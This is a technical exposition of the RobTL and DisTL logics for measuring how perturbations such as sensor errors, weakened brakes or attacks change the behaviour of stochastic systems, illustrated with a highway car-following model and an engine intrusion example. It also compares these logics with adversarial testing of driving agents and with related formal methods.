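With the crash penalty, the evolution metric is the largest increase in the probability of having crashed by any of the steps in OT. It can be positive even if the fault causes no additional crashes by the end. Suppose 5% of nominal runs crash, all after step 30, and 5% of perturbed runs crash, all before step 10. The distance is 0.05 from step 10 to step 30 and 0 at step 40, so the metric is 0.05 if OT includes a step from 10 to 30 and 0 if OT includes only step 40.

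In the 2021 paper, Castiglioni and colleagues justify the maximum on the grounds that if the largest distance is tolerable, so is the behaviour at every other observed step. They concede that this rates a program only by its worst performance. A fault that causes a distance of 0.3 at one of 40 steps and 0 at all others scores 0.3, while a fault that causes 0.25 at every step scores 0.25. Averaging over the 40 steps would reverse the order, giving 0.0075 and 0.25. Castiglioni and colleagues note that their theory would also work with another way of combining the steps.

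The 2021 version also multiplies each distance by a discount factor that may fall over time, for applications in which late differences matter less. The discount suits crashes badly because it makes late ones count for little. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a fault that always causes a crash at step 40 and never earlier would contribute only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. *DisTL* omits the discount.

### How the penalty changes the answer

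All these distances depend on the scale of the penalty. For the toll booth vehicle, for example, the penalty is the remaining distance, at first 10,000 metres, divided by a number that changes during the drive: 10,000 for the first 100 steps, 7,000 for the next 100, 2,500 for the next 75 and 10 for the last 76. Castiglioni and colleagues change the divisor because a penalty with a fixed divisor of 10,000 would shrink as the vehicle approached the booth, and could lose important information about its behaviour nearby.

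The first three divisors fit the planned drive closely. The vehicle starts at 25 metres per second and can accelerate at 0.25 m/s² up to 40 metres per second. If a step lasts one second and the vehicle accelerates continuously to its top speed, it has about 6,450 metres left after 100 steps and 2,450 after 200. Its penalty is then just below 1 whenever the divisor changes. A vehicle still 30 metres away when the last divisor took effect would get a penalty of 3. Since penalties may not exceed 1, the formula needs a cap, which the paper does not include.

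For the final position, Castiglioni and colleagues try tolerances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With a divisor of 10, these correspond to average errors of 1, 3 and 5 metres. With the original divisor of 10,000, they would correspond to 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 metres, and a vehicle that always stopped 900 metres short of the booth would meet even the strictest tolerance.

Rescaling makes errors from different parts of a drive hard to compare. An error of 5 metres counts as 0.002 just before the last change of divisor and as 0.5 just after it, although nothing about the vehicle has changed. In the evolution metric, an error of 1 metre at the end counts for more than one of 900 metres at the start.

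The highway penalties are just as sensitive. Suppose a fault reduces the gap from 30 metres to 20 in every run. The distance then depends on the desired gap in the formula:

| Desired gap | Nominal penalty | Perturbed penalty | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 m | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 80 m | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The fault does not show up at all if the desired gap is short, and it looks smaller if the gap is very long, because the penalty then has to cover a wider range. What a threshold of 0.1 means for safety therefore depends on the penalty.

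The shape of the penalty can change which of two faults looks worse. Suppose the nominal gap is always 40 metres. Fault A reduces it to 30 metres in every run, and fault B reduces it to almost nothing in one run out of five. Under the gap penalty, A has a distance of 0.25 and B one of about 0.2, so A looks worse. Squaring the penalty gives large losses more weight. A's distance then drops to about 0.06 while B's stays at about 0.2, so B looks worse.

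Combining several objectives in one penalty can hide a loss in one of them. For their three water tanks, Castiglioni and colleagues define a penalty for each tank and another that is the largest of the three. If a user combined the gap and speed penalties by taking the larger, a nominal car with a gap penalty of 0.25 and a speed penalty of 0.1 would have a combined penalty of 0.25. If a fault made the car drive more slowly and farther back, with a gap penalty of 0 and a speed penalty of 0.25, the combined penalty would still be 0.25, and the distance between the two behaviours would be 0. The speed penalty alone would give a distance of 0.15.

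## Specifying perturbations

Measuring the harm of a disturbance with RobTL requires an exact definition of the disturbance. Castiglioni and colleagues define a disturbance as a perturbation function p, which maps a data state d and a time step i to a probability distribution p(d, i) over data states.

For the ego car that follows one other car, suppose the gap sensor reads 3 metres too high at step 0 only. Then p(d, 0) puts all its probability on a copy of d in which the sensed gap ĝ is 3 metres larger. At every later step i, the perturbation has no effect, so p(d, i) puts all its probability on d. If the error at step 0 were random, p(d, 0) would spread its probability over many copies of d with different values of ĝ.

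### Alternating driving and disturbance

The perturbed evolution sequence Sᵖ alternates between the perturbation and the kernel "step":

Sᵖ₀(B) = ∫ p(d, 0)(B) dμ(d)

Sᵖᵢ₊₁(B) = ∫ ∫ p(d′, i+1)(B) dstep(d)(d′) dSᵖᵢ(d)

The first line disturbs the starting distribution μ. In the second line, the system moves from d to d′ as normal, and the perturbation then moves d′ into the set B with probability p(d′, i+1)(B). The perturbation acts last in each one-second step, after the policy and the environment, and the next step starts from the changed data state.

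In the earlier example, the true gap is 30 metres, the reading is 28, and the ego car is travelling at 25 metres per second behind a car travelling at 22. The policy commands −2 m/s², and the new gap is 28 + w/2 metres, where w is the acceleration of the car ahead. The perturbation raises the reading to 31 metres. If the policy then brakes at only 1 m/s², the new gap is 27.5 + w/2 metres, half a metre shorter, and the ego car is 1 metre per second faster than it would have been. If the policy gives the same command with and without the perturbation during the next second, the difference in the gap grows to 1.5 metres, although the sensor is working normally again.

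quasylab's *STARK*, the tool's code repository, describes simulation in the same terms. The only difference between a perturbed run and a nominal one is that the perturbation can change each new data state.

### A small language for perturbations

Users build perturbations from four constructions:

- **nil** has no effect at any step.
- **f@τ** applies the function f once, after τ steps. The function maps a data state to a distribution over data states.
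- **p₁ ; p₂** runs p₁ and starts p₂ at the step after p₁ has finished.
- **pⁿ** runs p n times in a row.

Two auxiliary functions turn such an expression into a perturbation function. "Effect" gives the change to make at the current step, and "next" gives the perturbation that remains for the following step. For f@τ, the effect is f if τ = 0 and no change otherwise, while "next" lowers τ by one, or returns nil if τ is already 0. For p₁ ; p₂, the effect is that of p₁, while "next" advances p₁ and leaves p₂ unchanged, or returns p₂ alone if nothing of p₁ remains. Applying "next" i times and then "effect" gives the change at step i.

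Suppose a variable k holds the share of the commanded braking that the brakes deliver, normally 1. The function "weak" sets k to 0.6 and "restore" sets it back to 1. The perturbation weak@2 ; restore@0 then unfolds as follows:

| Step | Current perturbation | Effect | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | weak@2 ; restore@0 | no change | weak@1 ; restore@0 |
| 1 | weak@1 ; restore@0 | no change | weak@0 ; restore@0 |
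| 2 | weak@0 ; restore@0 | weak | restore@0 |
| 3 | restore@0 | restore | nil |
| 4 | nil | no change | nil |

The brakes are weak for one second, from step 2 to step 3. To keep them weak for five seconds, the user writes `weak@2 ; restore@4`. The countdown for `restore` starts at step 3, so the brakes recover at step 7.

Repeating a perturbation can produce a regular pattern. For example, (f@4)³ applies f at steps 4, 9 and 14, which could represent a sensor that fails briefly every five seconds.

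The published rules for repetition have a flaw when there is no delay. According to the text of *RobTL*, (f@0)² should apply f twice, and the paper's examples use such expressions for disturbances at consecutive steps. But the formal rule for "next" turns (f@0)² into nil ; (f@0)¹, whose first step has no effect. The rule for "effect" also gives p⁰ the effect of p, although p⁰ should do nothing. Taken literally, the rules apply f three times, at steps 0, 2 and 4. The examples below treat nil ; p as p and p⁰ as nil, which restores the intended meaning.

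### Four disturbances on the highway

The following perturbations for the running example are illustrations, with invented sizes and times:

| Disturbance | Variable changed | Function | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the sensed gap | ĝ | "noise" adds a random error, uniform between −3 and 3 m | (noise@0)⁴⁰ |
| Weaker brakes | k, share of braking delivered | "weak" sets k to 0.6 | weak@10 |
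| Delayed command | ℓ, delay in seconds | "late" sets ℓ from 0 to 1 | late@10 |
| Harder braking by the car ahead | m, lowest acceleration of that car | "hard" sets m from −4 to −8 m/s², "normal" sets it back | hard@10 ; normal@2 |

The noise must be applied 40 times because the environment overwrites the reading every second, erasing the previous error. The function must also keep readings within the variable's range of 0 to 200 metres. A single change to k weakens the brakes for the rest of the drive because nothing else in the model changes k. At full braking, the ego car then decelerates at 3 m/s² instead of 5, and its stopping distance from 25 metres per second grows from 62.5 to about 104 metres.

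To weaken the brakes, the model needs the extra variable k, and the environment must multiply every braking command by it. Changing the acceleration command a instead would have no effect, because the perturbation acts after the environment has already used the command, and the policy overwrites a at the start of the next second. Switching off the engine's cooling in *RobTL* does work, because that controller does not change the setting for several steps at a time.

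The delayed command needs two extra variables. One stores the previous second's command, and the other, ℓ, determines whether the environment carries out the new command or the stored one. With a delay of one second, a car at 25 metres per second travels about 25 metres before it starts to respond.

A related mechanism, called "feedback", could change commands directly. It comes from *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Twins Through Statistical Model Checking* (Castiglioni, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024), which extends STARK to digital twins, simulated copies that monitor and correct physical machines. Feedback acts between the program and the environment, so it can alter a command before the machine carries it out. It was designed to make corrections, but a user could in principle write an actuator fault the same way.

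The environment normally draws the acceleration of the car ahead from between −4 and 2 m/s². From step 10 to step 13, m is −8 and the car brakes harder than 4 m/s² in 40% of seconds. A perturbation could instead lower the car's speed u directly, but it would then also have to correct the true gap, the reading and possibly the crash flag, because the environment has already computed all three for that second.

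A badly mounted sensor might have the same error for the whole drive, but the function "noise" draws a new error each second. Since f depends only on the current data state, the user must draw the constant error once, store it in a variable and let the environment add it to every reading. The language also has no operator for running two perturbations at the same time, so the user has to write one function to disturb the sensor and the brakes together.

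### Why true and sensed values need separate variables

If one variable g served as both the true gap and the sensor reading, a sensor error of 3 metres would move the lead car 3 metres farther away. The errors would also add up, because the environment computes each new gap from the old one. Forty such errors would put the lead car 120 metres too far away, even without counting the policy's reactions to them.

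With two variables, the error can only affect the true gap through the policy's decisions. Castiglioni and colleagues use this separation for a robot that must stop at a series of waypoints. At every step, their perturbation sets the sensed speed to the physical speed minus a random amount. The robot's controller calculates its braking distance from the sensed speed, so it may brake too late and miss the waypoint. The perturbation affects the physical speed only through this late braking. It uses an additional operator, p^∞, which repeats p forever. A RobTL formula has a finite horizon, so pⁿ with a large enough n has the same effect.

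### Chosen and worst-case disturbances

A perturbation can be random and can depend on the data state. For example, a function could raise the reading only when the true gap is below 20 metres. The user chooses the perturbation, and RobTL evaluates it without searching for a more harmful one.

Adversarial testing searches for perturbations that make the agent fail. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, a second neural network learned to make a driving agent crash during an unprotected left turn. At each step, this adversary picked a target acceleration. An optimisation procedure then used the agent's own network to find a change in the observation that would bring the agent's action close to the target. No number in the observation could change by more than ε. The adversary earned a reward only for collisions, so it could learn to combine several small changes over time.

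A driver trained with PPO, a standard learning method, succeeded in all undisturbed episodes. Under attack, its average success rate fell to 41.3% for ε = 0.01, 3.5% for ε = 0.03 and 1% for ε = 0.05. The rate for ε = 0.01 varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, but the rates for the two larger values hardly varied.

The timing of a perturbation matters as well as its size. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* limited a similar adversary to 5 steps per episode, out of at most 30, and let it learn when to act. The PPO driver's success rate still fell from 100% to 17.8% at ε = 0.03 and to 12.7% at ε = 0.05.

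These figures do not show how much worse optimised changes are than random ones, because *Robust Driving Control* measured only how far random noise shifted the drivers' actions, not how many collisions it caused. The random noise was also smaller, since its limit of 0.05 applied to the combined size of all the changes, whereas the adversary could change every number by 0.05.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, more directly compare random noise with noise chosen to cause collisions. They tested a commercial truck planner, which uses rules and optimisation instead of a learned policy, while another vehicle cut in ahead. The noise disturbed the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs when they drew the noise at random from a normal distribution, but it collided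 in 94.6% of 300 runs when a learning algorithm chose the noise.

The two results are compatible because, under the normal distribution, the noise that the algorithm chose is far less likely than typical random noise. A RobTL formula that used the random noise as its perturbation and the crash flag as its penalty would therefore measure a distance close to 0. This would be correct for a sensor whose errors follow that distribution, but it would give almost no information about robustness to an attacker. It could also mislead if real errors tended to occur at dangerous moments, for instance if the sensor overestimated the gap whenever the car ahead braked. A user who suspects such a link can include it in the perturbation, but testing with the random noise would not reveal it.

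A user could write a trained adversary as the function f, since f may be any measurable function of the data state. Limiting the adversary to five attacks would require a counter variable. RobTL would then measure the harm done by that adversary, but the user would have to train it beforehand, and again for each new policy. Training also cannot prove that no stronger attack exists.

### What the user must know

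To write a perturbation, the user must know which variables change, when and how. The model must contain those variables, and the user must be able to alter them between steps. This is easy for a sensor reading in highway-env, because the user can change the observation table before passing it to the network. To weaken the brakes, the user must change the simulator's code, which is possible only because highway-env is open-source.

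The size and distribution of the disturbance can be harder to obtain. Warner and colleagues note that measuring real sensor noise is expensive and that the result applies to only one hardware configuration. They instead start from a requirement that the standard deviation of the error along the road be at most 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, which is 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. They argue that a sensor that meets this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument covers only the size of the errors, so a sensor whose errors are small but always in the same direction would need a separate check.

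Sometimes the user knows that real traffic will differ from the simulator, but not how. They then cannot write a perturbation, so they cannot use RobTL until someone proposes a specific difference. In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) wrote both their highway controller and the surrounding traffic in STARK, so they could specify perturbations for RobTL. For learned agents, they discuss DisTL, which needs no perturbation.

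## RobTL and the comparison of normal with perturbed driving

A RobTL formula combines a penalty function that defines the harm to measure, a perturbation that describes what goes wrong, a threshold and a time frame. In words, one such formula is "if the gap sensor once reads 3 metres too high, the gap penalty rises by at most 0.02 over the next ten seconds".

RobTL has two layers, distance expressions and formulas. A distance expression maps the nominal and perturbed behaviour to a number between 0 and 1. A formula compares such numbers with thresholds, so it is true or false.

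### Distance expressions

In *RobTL*, Castiglioni and colleagues define the expressions below. Each has a value at every time step τ, and intervals are relative to τ, so [2,5] means steps 12 to 15 when τ is 10.

| Expression | Value at step τ |
|---|---|
| <ρ | how much worse the perturbed behaviour is than the nominal one |
| >ρ | how much worse the nominal behaviour is than the perturbed one |
| F[a,b] e | the smallest value of e in the interval |
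| G[a,b] e | the largest value of e in the interval |
| e₁ U[a,b] e₂ | for each step t in the interval, take the larger of e₂ at t and the highest earlier e₁ in the interval; the value is the smallest of these results |
| min(e₁, e₂), max(e₁, e₂) | the smaller or larger of the two values |
| w₁·e₁ + … + wₖ·eₖ | a weighted average, with positive weights that add up to 1 |
| σ(e, ≤ ζ) | 0 if e ≤ ζ and 1 otherwise (also with <, ≥ or >) |

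RobTL has two basic distances because the underlying hemimetric is one-sided. If a fault makes the car keep a longer gap in every run, <ρ_gap is 0. To detect a change in the gap penalty in either direction, the user can write max(<ρ_gap, >ρ_gap).

Combining distances is safer than combining penalties. In an earlier example, a fault made the car drive more slowly and farther back, but the loss of speed did not show up in a penalty defined as the larger of the gap and speed penalties. The expression max(<ρ_gap, <ρ_speed) computes the two distances separately, as 0 and 0.15, and returns the larger, 0.15.

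F and G are the numerical counterparts of "eventually" and "always". In their 2022 preprint, Castiglioni and colleagues explain that "eventually" takes a minimum because it corresponds to the best case, which is the smallest distance, while "always" takes a maximum because it can only be as good as the worst case. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) does the reverse because a large margin is good in STL, whereas a small distance is good in RobTL.

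F means "eventually" and G means "always" only when the formula sets an upper limit on the distance. Suppose the distance is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05 at steps 1 to 4, so that F[1,4] gives 0.05 and G[1,4] gives 0.3. "F at most 0.05" means that the distance is 0.05 or less at some step, and "G at most 0.3" means that it never exceeds 0.3. Lower limits swap these roles, so "F at least 0.05" means that the distance is 0.05 or more at every step, and "G at least 0.3" means that it is 0.3 or more at some step. Formulas about successful attacks contain lower limits, so F does not mean "eventually" in them.

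"Until" can express that a car recovers before something worse happens. Take the same gap distances, and suppose the fault also causes a few crashes:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| <ρ_gap | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| <ρ_crash | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The value of <ρ_crash U[1,4] <ρ_gap is 0.05, which comes from step 4. It meets a limit of 0.05, but that limit then applies to both distances, and few people would accept a fault that adds five crashes per hundred runs. The comparison operator σ gives each distance its own limit:

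σ(<ρ_crash, ≤ 0.01) U[1,4] σ(<ρ_gap, ≤ 0.05)

Over steps 1 to 4, the gap part is now 1, 1, 1, 0 and the crash part is 0, 0, 1, 1. The gap recovers at step 4, but the crash distance has already broken its limit at step 3, so the whole expression has the worst value, 1.

### Formulas

The basic formula is Δ(e, p) ⋈ η, where e is a distance expression, p is a perturbation, η is a threshold from 0 to 1, and ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. To evaluate it at step τ, we leave the nominal evolution sequence unchanged before τ and apply p from τ onwards. We then compute e at τ for the nominal and perturbed sequences and compare the result with η. The perturbation's steps are counted from τ, so weak@10 evaluated at step 5 weakens the brakes at step 15.

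Larger formulas join basic ones with "not", "and" and a bounded "until", from which "or", "implies", ◇ and □ are defined as usual. In φ U[5,10] ψ, the condition φ has to hold only at steps inside the interval, so it may be false at steps 0 to 4. RobTL also cuts off every interval that extends beyond a fixed horizon h.

A RobTL formula is true or false of the whole system at a given step, not of a single run. The operator □ ranges over time steps, and RobTL has no operator for the share of runs that meet a condition. Probabilities affect a formula's truth only through the distances.

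In the 2022 preprint, Castiglioni and colleagues use an implication to define a property they call adaptability:

Δ(<ρ, p) ≤ η₁ → Δ(G[k,h] <ρ, p) ≤ η₂

The formula requires that if the perturbation changes the behaviour by at most η₁ at the start, the distance between normal and perturbed behaviour is at most η₂ from step k to the horizon. For example, when the gap is below 40 metres, a perturbation that puts the ego car 4 metres closer to the car ahead raises the gap penalty by 0.1. With η₁ = 0.1, k = 10 and η₂ = 0.02, this perturbation satisfies the premise, so the distance must correspond to at most 0.8 metres of lost gap from the tenth second on. If the perturbation moves the car 5 metres closer, the premise is false and the formula is true however the driver reacts.

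### Applying a disturbance once or many times

Time operators exist in both layers, and their position changes the meaning of a formula. Let "high" add 3 metres to the sensed gap, and compare:

Δ(G[0,2] <ρ_gap, high@0) ≤ 0.02

□[0,2] (Δ(<ρ_gap, high@0) ≤ 0.02)

Both formulas seem to mean that, for two seconds, the sensor error shortens the gap by at most 0.02 of the desired 40 metres, or 0.8 metres. In the formula with G, the error occurs only at step 0, and the comparison covers its effects on the later steps. In the earlier example, the true gap was the same at step 0, 0.5 metres shorter at step 1 and 1.5 metres shorter at step 2, assuming the same command in the following second. Dividing these differences by the desired gap gives distances of 0, 0.0125 and 0.0375. The largest exceeds 0.02, so the formula is false.

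The formula with □ applies the error afresh at each step, to a car that has driven normally until then, and compares the gaps at that same step. At that moment only the sensor reading differs, because the policy has not yet reacted, so the distance is 0 every time and the formula is true. It would be true even for a policy that always crashed one second after the error.

A useful requirement often needs both operators:

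□[0,30] (Δ(G[0,10] <ρ_gap, high@0) ≤ 0.02)

The formula holds if the distance between normal and perturbed driving stays at or below 0.02 for the ten seconds after the error, whichever step from 0 to 30 the error occurs at. The outer □ sets the range of steps at which the error can occur, and the inner G sets how long the limit applies afterwards. The horizon is 40 seconds, and checking the formula takes 31 sets of perturbed runs, one for each starting step. If F[5,10] replaces G[0,10], the distance only has to be at or below 0.02 at some moment between five and ten seconds after the error.

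A formula for an error that recurs every second must repeat the perturbation itself, as in Δ(G[0,40] <ρ_gap, (high@0)⁴⁰) ≤ 0.02. Neither position of the operator describes such an error. Each application under □ starts from the nominal behaviour, so the effects do not accumulate.

The two positions are easy to confuse, even in published examples. For an attack that switches off the engine's cooling, Castiglioni and colleagues write a formula of the form φ U[τ₁,τ₂] (Δ(<ρ_fn, p) ≤ η), where ρ_fn is the penalty for missed alarms. They intend the right-hand part to mean that the detector copes with an attack starting at the step where that part is evaluated. But at that step the attack changes only the cooling setting, and the average of missed alarms cannot change until later. The distance is therefore 0, so the right-hand part always holds, and so does the whole formula. Putting G[0,k] before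 <ρ_fn would measure the detector's performance over the k steps after the attack starts.

### An attack that avoids the alarm

Castiglioni and colleagues test RobTL most fully with another attack on the engine, one that falsifies its temperature signal. The controller turns on the cooling for five steps when the temperature it receives is at least 99.8 degrees. The intrusion detector reads the true temperature and raises a warning if that temperature is above 101 degrees while the cooling is off. The attack succeeds if the engine runs hot without triggering a warning.

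From step 100 to step 200, the attacker adds a random negative offset to the temperature that the controller receives. The offset is uniform between 0 and a limit of −1, −1.5 or −2 degrees. Cooling therefore tends to start late. At a true temperature of 101 degrees, for example, the falsified reading is never below 99.8 with a limit of −1, but it is below 99.8 a fifth of the time with −1.5 and two fifths of the time with −2.

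Castiglioni and colleagues first computed the distances in temperature and stress at each step from 90 to 300. For all three offsets, the temperature differed most during the attack. Smaller differences remained afterwards because the attack had delayed the engine's regular behaviour. Larger offsets had larger effects, most clearly on stress.

They then fixed the offset at −1.5 and wrote a formula for a successful attack:

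◇[0,h] (φ′ → φ″)

φ′ = Δ(F[100,200] <ρ_temp, p) ≥ η₁ ∧ Δ(G[100,200] <ρ_temp, p) ≤ η₂

φ″ = Δ(G[100,210] <ρ_warn, p) ≤ η₃ ∧ Δ(G[100,210] <ρ_stress, p) ≥ η₄

The premise φ′ means that the error in the reading stays between η₁ and η₂ throughout the attack. The conclusion φ″ means that the probability of a warning does not rise by more than η₃ at any step, while stress rises by at least η₄ at some step. *RobTL* does not give values for η₁ and η₂. With an average offset of 0.75 degrees and a scale of 150 degrees, the distance is about 0.005, which would have to lie between η₁ and η₂.

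After several experiments, Castiglioni and colleagues concluded that the attack succeeds if η₃ is 0.06 or more and η₄ is 0.45 or less. Stress rises in increments of 0.02, so an increase of 0.45 means 22 or 23 more steps of overheating per run. When they varied the start of the whole perturbation from step 0 to step 50, both distances changed only by amounts on the order of 0.001. A check that returns "unknown" when the statistical error is too large for a verdict supported the threshold of 0.06.

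Castiglioni and colleagues chose the thresholds to fit the results, so these numbers describe the attack but are not a test against a requirement fixed in advance. For a car, someone would have to decide, before looking at the distances, how much smaller a gap or how much more crash risk is acceptable.

The attack may also be less stealthy than one would infer from 0.06, because G takes the largest increase in warning probability at any single step, and warnings can switch off again. If the attack raised that probability by six percentage points at each step, and affected different runs each time, the detector could raise a warning in every run within 17 steps. If the warning flag stayed at 1 after the first warning, <ρ_warn would measure the probability of detection so far.

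The formula also contains an error. The accompanying explanation begins with "whenever", which calls for □, but the formula has ◇, so the implication needs to hold at only one starting step. It holds whenever its premise is false, which is certain at the horizon. If the perturbation starts at step h, its first 100 steps do nothing and RobTL cuts off the comparison at h. The reading error is then 0, which is below any positive η₁, so the premise is false. As printed, the formula is therefore true of every engine. The thresholds remain informative because Castiglioni and colleagues also computed the warning and stress distances separately from the implication.

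### Logics for single runs

Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL) expresses how likely a run is to meet a condition, for example that a car avoids a collision for 40 seconds with probability at least 0.98. One PCTL formula cannot compare the car with and without a fault, but a user can compute the probability for each version and subtract. With the crash penalty, the difference equals the RobTL distance whenever the fault increases the risk. With a graded penalty such as lost gap, one pair of probabilities is not enough, because the distance depends on the whole distribution of penalties.

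An ordinary RobTL formula limits only how much a perturbation increases the crash probability, so a driver that already crashes often without the perturbation can pass. RobTL can express an absolute bound on crashes, as PCTL does, only indirectly. The user writes a perturbation that sets the crash flag to 1 in every run. If the nominal crash probability is p, the distance between the nominal and perturbed behaviour is 1 − p, so requiring a distance of at least 0.98 limits p to at most 0.02.

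STL robustness seems closer to RobTL. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes STL robustness as the amount of additive noise that a signal tolerates before the formula's truth value changes. But this noise is added to a finished recording, so the policy cannot react to it. If the smallest gap in a run is 13 metres and the limit is 10, every recorded gap could be almost 3 metres shorter without breaking the limit. If a gap sensor is wrong by 3 metres during the drive, however, the policy reacts to the wrong reading, and the true gap may shrink by much more than 3 metres or not at all.

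### Logics for several runs

Logics for hyperproperties can relate several runs in one formula. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) adds variables for starting states to PCTL, so that a formula can compare, add, subtract and multiply probabilities from different starting states. One of its examples is a computer security requirement that the probability of each publicly visible outcome must not depend on a secret input. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) proves that naming several random runs lets a more general version of PCTL express properties it otherwise could not.

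*Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019) extends this approach to real-valued signals in continuous time. Its logic can express sensitivity properties, which relate several paths of a system, and its algorithms use simulated runs. *HypRL* (2025) assigns a robustness value to each tuple of trajectories and uses these values to train several policies together.

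Comparing randomly chosen runs is different from comparing distributions. Two independent runs of the same system can have different penalties, but the RobTL distance between the system and itself is always 0.

HyperPCTL can nevertheless express some RobTL formulas. To do this, we put the nominal and the faulty car into one Markov chain, with a labelled starting state for each, and write:

∀σ ∀σ′ (nominal_σ ∧ faulty_σ′ → P(◇[1,40] crash_σ′) − P(◇[1,40] crash_σ) ≤ 0.03)

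This means the fault raises the probability of a crash within 40 seconds by at most 0.03. If no run starts with a crash, this condition is equivalent to the RobTL formula Δ(G[40,40] <ρ_crash, p) ≤ 0.03.

A penalty with finitely many values works too. For each value except the highest, we subtract the nominal probability of exceeding it from the perturbed one. We multiply each positive difference by the step up to the next value and add the results, which gives the Wasserstein distance. In the earlier example, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.2 in the nominal runs and 0 and 0.4 in the perturbed ones. Only the difference at 0.2 is positive. It is 0.5, and the next value is 0.2 higher, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. HyperPCTL can limit this distance by requiring the weighted differences in every subset to add up to no more than the limit, but ten differences require about a thousand inequalities.

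HyperPCTL is therefore more expressive than its usual description as a logic for runs of one system suggests, but it would be hard to apply to a learned driver. The published algorithm requires a finite Markov chain and must work with pairs of states to compare two starting states. A chain of 10,000 states has 100 million pairs, and a model with continuous gaps and speeds has infinitely many states.

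### Is RobTL the only logic of its kind?

In 2022, Castiglioni and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had proposed a formal framework for temporal properties of distances between behaviours. In *RobTL*, they dropped this qualification and called RobTL the only existing temporal logic for such properties. The HyperPCTL encoding shows that an older temporal logic can express some distances indirectly. Other researchers had also compared a system with an altered version of itself.

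The closest work is by a group that includes Tini, one of RobTL's designers. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) expresses distances between an original system and one with compromised sensors as formulas of differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control physical processes. It measures safety by the shortest distance from any reachable state to an unsafe one, and robustness by the ratio of this distance with and without the attack. In one example, a car travelling at 100 km/h must begin braking at least 40 metres before an obstacle and normally begins at 60 metres. An attack that shifts the distance reading by 10 metres can delay braking to 50 metres, which halves the margin from 20 metres to 10.

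Xiang and colleagues can prove an upper bound on the safety lost to any sensor offset within a chosen limit, whereas a RobTL formula measures the effect of one perturbation written by the user. However, they measure distances between sets of possible states, so a state that occurs once in a million runs counts as much as a common one. They also need a mathematical description of the controller and the physics, which would be hard to work with for a large neural policy in a simulator such as highway-env.

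Researchers had already used related logics to compare two systems, but without measuring how far apart they are. In *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (2019), Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues set out to prove, for instance, that of two cars, the one that starts emergency braking sooner collides at a lower speed. Their method can relate the two cars at different moments, whereas RobTL always compares the same time step, so a car that makes its usual lane change two seconds late differs from the nominal car during those two seconds. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) gives ways to prove that an attacked and an unattacked system agree on chosen variables.

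Conformance research studies whether one system can substitute for another. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2020) develops a statistical test of whether two systems approximately agree on a set of STL specifications. It applies the test to the settling times of two lane-keeping controllers, one of them a neural network, so the statistical comparison of learned driving controllers with other systems predates RobTL. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) measures how close the outputs of two random systems are under the same input, and examines when STL guarantees for one carry over to the other. Both papers use STL formulas to describe individual runs and compare the systems outside the logic.

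RobTL can therefore be called unique only in a narrow sense. Among these approaches, it is the only temporal logic whose basic formulas contain both a perturbation and a distance between probability distributions. Xiang and colleagues had already written distances between two systems as logical formulas, though in a dynamic logic without probabilities, and had published a preliminary version in 2023.

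## DisTL and the comparison of driving with a stated distribution

To check a RobTL formula, the user must write down a perturbation and run the system with it. Castiglioni and colleagues designed DisTL for situations in which this is impossible. The user may not know which variables a disturbance changes, or when and how, or may have only data recorded after deployment and no complete model of the system. DisTL formulas therefore contain no perturbation and instead compare the system's distribution at a time step with one that the user states, such as the distribution of gaps a careful driver would keep.

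### Checking recorded drives

DisTL has a practical advantage over RobTL for a neural policy that runs in an outside simulator such as highway-env. It requires only a log of the runs, so the user needs no access to the network or the simulator's code, whereas RobTL requires someone to change the data state between the steps of a run. In the running example, the log could list the true gap, the speed and the crash flag at each of 40 steps in 100 independent runs. The 100 gaps recorded at step 12 are then a sample from the distribution of gaps at that step.

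The published algorithm starts by simulating the system, but its later stages use only the resulting samples, so logged runs could replace the simulation. Betancourt and Castiglioni also choose DisTL when they discuss learned agents on the highway.

With DisTL, one set of runs is enough to check many formulas. The earlier RobTL formula about a sensor error at any step from 0 to 30 required 31 sets of perturbed runs, while a DisTL formula about the same steps requires only one set.

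The log must contain true values, not just the sensor readings that the policy receives. The result also applies only to the conditions in which the runs took place. Logs from cars with worn brakes can show that the gaps are too short, even if nobody suspects the brakes, but a DisTL formula cannot identify the cause.

### Targets and brinks

In DisTL's two basic formulas, μ is the stated distribution, ρ is a penalty function and q is a number from 0 to 1. As before, W(μ, ν) measures how much worse ν is than μ, and S_τ is the system's distribution at step τ.

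- **target(μ, ρ, q)** treats μ as desirable. It holds at step τ if the system is worse than μ by at most q, so W(μ, S_τ) ≤ q.
- **brink(μ, ρ, q)** treats μ as hazardous. It holds at step τ if the system is better than μ by at least q, so W(S_τ, μ) ≥ q.

The published notation puts ρ and q in a superscript and a subscript. The distribution μ must cover every variable that ρ uses.

Castiglioni and colleagues include q in both formulas to account for uncertainty. Few systems match a desired distribution exactly, so "target" needs a tolerance. A system may appear slightly better than a hazardous distribution only because of noise, so "brink" needs a safety margin.

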